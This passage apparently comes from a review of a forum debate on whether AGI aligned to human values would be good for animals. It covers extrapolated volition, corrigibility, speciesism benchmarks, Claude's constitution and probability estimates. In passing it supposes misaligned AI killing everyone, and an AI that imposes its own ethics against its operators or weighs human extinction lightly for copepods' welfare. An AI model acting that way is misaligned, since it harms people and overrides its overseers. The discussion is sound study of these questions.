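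The philosopher Adrià Moret (2023) objected that Yudkowsky's proposal protects animals only if humans turn out to care about them. His alternative, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, directly includes the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could reply that it would already include animals if people would want that on reflection. That is true, but if people wouldn't want that, the animals alone would be harmed by the mistake. Moret thinks there is a strong moral reason to prefer his version because it would make suffering on an astronomical scale less likely.

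One problem with his proposal is that it isn't clear what a hen would want if she knew more and thought faster, or whether she would still be a hen. Another is the number of animals. Eckerström Liedholm cites a warning from a writer named Dearnaley about the "tyranny of the tiny". The sea contains vast numbers of copepods, crustaceans usually a millimetre or two long. If copepods can feel and an AI added up everyone's welfare, their interests could outweigh humanity's, and the AI might treat human extinction as a minor side effect of making the sea more pleasant for them. Giving each copepod much less weight than a person would help only if the weight were small enough to offset their numbers, and nobody knows what the right weight is. Eckerström Liedholm therefore fears that campaigners who push for an ideal AI could do more harm than good.

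Nobody knows how to build either version. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026), Dickens writes that ten years ago he expected researchers to align AI (make it pursue the goals people intend) by something like coherent extrapolated volition, and he was fairly confident that such an AI would see that factory farming is wrong. Developers have instead trained models on human writing, people's ratings of the models' answers and written lists of principles. Dickens finds it hard to predict how a superintelligence trained this way would weigh people's wish to eat meat against an animal's wish not to suffer.

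Developers could also make AI corrigible, meaning that it follows its operators' instructions and lets them change its goals. Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, leans towards this because he thinks our current values are probably wrong in ways we haven't noticed, and a corrigible AI would give us time to improve them. Stewart replied that whoever controlled such an AI might never choose to improve those values. With corrigible AI, the treatment of animals will depend on the values of the few people who control it or, if it is widely available, on those of most people.

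### What AI models have learned about animals

Current models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so researchers have tested which attitudes to animals the models have picked up. In an early study cited by Eckerström Liedholm, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found cultural biases against certain animals in several kinds of AI system.

The most detailed test so far is SpeciesismBench, which Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues described in *Speciesism in AI* (2025). Its 1,003 items test whether models can recognise speciesist statements and whether they judge them to be wrong. The models reliably recognised the statements but rarely condemned them, and often treated speciesist attitudes as acceptable.

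The researchers also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists had used on people. When asked directly, the models gave slightly less speciesist answers than people did, but they were more likely than people to save one human instead of several animals. They may have been responding to intelligence rather than species. When a story described a human and an animal as mentally equal, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to save it. By contrast, many adults favour a human over an equally clever monkey.

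In a third test, the researchers asked models to write text excusing harm to animals. The models often did so for farmed animals and refused for others. They had evidently learned the distinction people make between pigs and dogs, and people's reasons for it.

Another test, AnimalHarmBench, measures whether a model's advice could lead to animals being harmed. Artūrs Kaņepājs and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 questions from the titles of Reddit posts and generated another 2,500 by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other language models then rated whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm. The scores differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a developer's choices can change how a model treats animals, even when models have learned from similar text.

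These tests measure what a model writes when a question has already brought up animals. But people now also use AI agents for tasks such as booking holidays, and may never mention animals. Jasmine Brazilek's benchmark of March 2026 tests travel agents of this kind for what she calls implicit compassion. She sums up the result in the title of her post, "Your AI Travel agent would book you a bullfight". A model could explain why bullfighting is cruel and still buy the ticket, much as people who say they care about hens buy eggs from caged ones. If agents come to do most of the world's shopping, what they buy by default could matter more for animals than the opinions they express.

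It is less obvious what an agent should do instead. A tourist who asks for local culture may welcome a warning that the bull dies, but one who asks for a bullfight by name, where bullfighting is legal, could reasonably object if the agent refused. Eckerström Liedholm similarly argues that a rule that a model must never help plan a meal containing meat would annoy most users, so companies would be unlikely to adopt it.

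Anthropic has taken a looser approach with its model Claude. The company trains Claude partly on a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave and why. According to Dickens, the constitution includes "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among many values for Claude to weigh. Mentioning animals is unusual in such documents. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. The review also covered about 70 university courses on AI or computing ethics, and none discussed AI's effects on animals, although one covered wildlife preservation. Bollard checked the missions and principles of six leading AI companies, including Anthropic, for his newsletter some years ago and found no mention of animals.

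Claude's constitution lists animal welfare as one consideration among others, which leaves open how much weight it should get. If a farmer asks Claude to help design a shed for 40,000 chickens, Claude has to weigh the birds' welfare along with the farmer's freedom to run a legal business and the usefulness of the answer. Dickens guesses that an AI trained on such a constitution would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it works for. He isn't sure that anyone should want it to, because an AI willing to impose its ethics on everyone could cause a catastrophe if its ethics were even slightly wrong. Developers may also train future systems quite differently, so Claude's constitution is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would treat hens.

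### The March 2026 estimates

The debate produced 18 posts, according to the organisers' round-up, *Best of*. Readers also voted by placing themselves on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Steven Rouk, a commenter, described the final result as a slight majority for disagreement. The votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap at "mostly agree". The voters were forum readers who chose to take part, so the result shows little more than how unsettled the question is among people interested in it.

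Eckerström Liedholm's estimate was about 30 per cent. He started at 50 per cent, to represent complete ignorance, and lowered it because he thinks AGI is most likely to go well for humans if developers align it with something close to the values of an average person today. Those values allow factory farming and include little concern for wild animals. He also thinks AGI will be worse for animals the sooner it arrives, because values will have had less time to change.

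His definitions account for part of the low figure. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now, but for animals he requires the balance of good and bad experiences to be meaningfully better than today and positive overall. He includes wild animals, whose lives he thinks are somewhat more likely than not to be bad on balance. A future without factory farms could therefore fail his test if the lives of wild animals stayed the same. Someone who asked only whether animals would be better off than they are now might accept all his reasoning and still give a much higher number.

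Dickens reached 70 per cent by considering how people might succeed in aligning a superintelligence. He gives a 30 per cent chance that AI development takes a long time or that humanity deliberately stops it, which would leave time for a deep solution such as coherent extrapolated volition. He gives another 15 per cent to the possibility that something like current methods turns out to work. In most of the remaining cases, misaligned AI kills everyone. He thinks a deep solution would have an 80 per cent chance of being good for animals and current methods a 50 per cent chance, so:

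(30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) ÷ (30% + 15%) = 31.5% ÷ 45% = 70%

Dickens's answer is an average of 80 and 50 per cent, so it can't fall below 50 per cent however likely it is that current methods will be the ones that work. He could therefore agree with Eckerström Liedholm about the most probable route to success and still be 20 points more optimistic. The rest of the gap comes from how each treats ignorance. Dickens says he has no idea what current methods would mean for animals, so he leaves that figure at 50 per cent. Eckerström Liedholm goes lower because of how people behave now, which seems right if the AI really would copy present values. But the same values could lead to very different treatment once people no longer needed animals for food, which is a reason to stay nearer 50 per cent.

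Jim Buhler, a researcher who writes about the limits of long-range forecasting, voted 0 per cent, the neutral point between disagreement and agreement, because he thinks we have no good reason to believe either that things would go well for animals or the opposite. In his view, there are many considerations on each side, any of which could reverse the answer, and we have surely missed some. Weighing the ones we know about takes judgement, and he sees little reason to think our judgement on such questions is better than chance. Tremlett wrote that he would also choose 0 per cent if AGI led to an uncontrollable superintelligence, because his expectations would then be worthless.

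Buhler's scepticism is a useful check on tentative estimates like 30 and 70 per cent, but it seems too sweeping to apply to every part of the question. We know a fair amount about why farmers adopted cages and how shoppers respond to prices, which should help somewhat in forecasting the more familiar futures, though very little in forecasting what happens to wildlife on other planets.

Buhler also pointed out that the answer depends on what we compare the future with. If misaligned AI wiped out humanity, animal farming would presumably end too. A future that goes well for humans could therefore be better for farmed animals than the present but worse for them than human extinction. Hardly anyone would want human extinction for this reason, but it means that people who work to keep humans in control can't count the end of farming as a benefit of their work, since farming would presumably have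 ended anyway.

Peter Wildeford, another commenter, thought people were answering two different questions. On a causal reading, the statement means that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubted this because he expects developers to align AGI mainly by having it imitate human values of about 2025, after which the fate of animals would depend on how human morals happened to develop. On an evidential reading, the question is what we should expect for animals if we know only that AGI went well for humans. That outcome would suggest enormous economic growth and new technology, which would probably move society away from factory farming. He chose a position near the middle of the scale as a compromise between the two readings.

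The distinction matters when deciding what to work on. A person could accept the evidential reading, expect factory farms to close, and still think that making AI safe for humans does nothing in particular for animals. Kankyoku also put the chance of a good outcome for animals at 70 per cent, but argued that this isn't high enough to leave animals out of efforts to align AI. It leaves a 30 per cent chance that things go well for people and badly for everything else that can feel.
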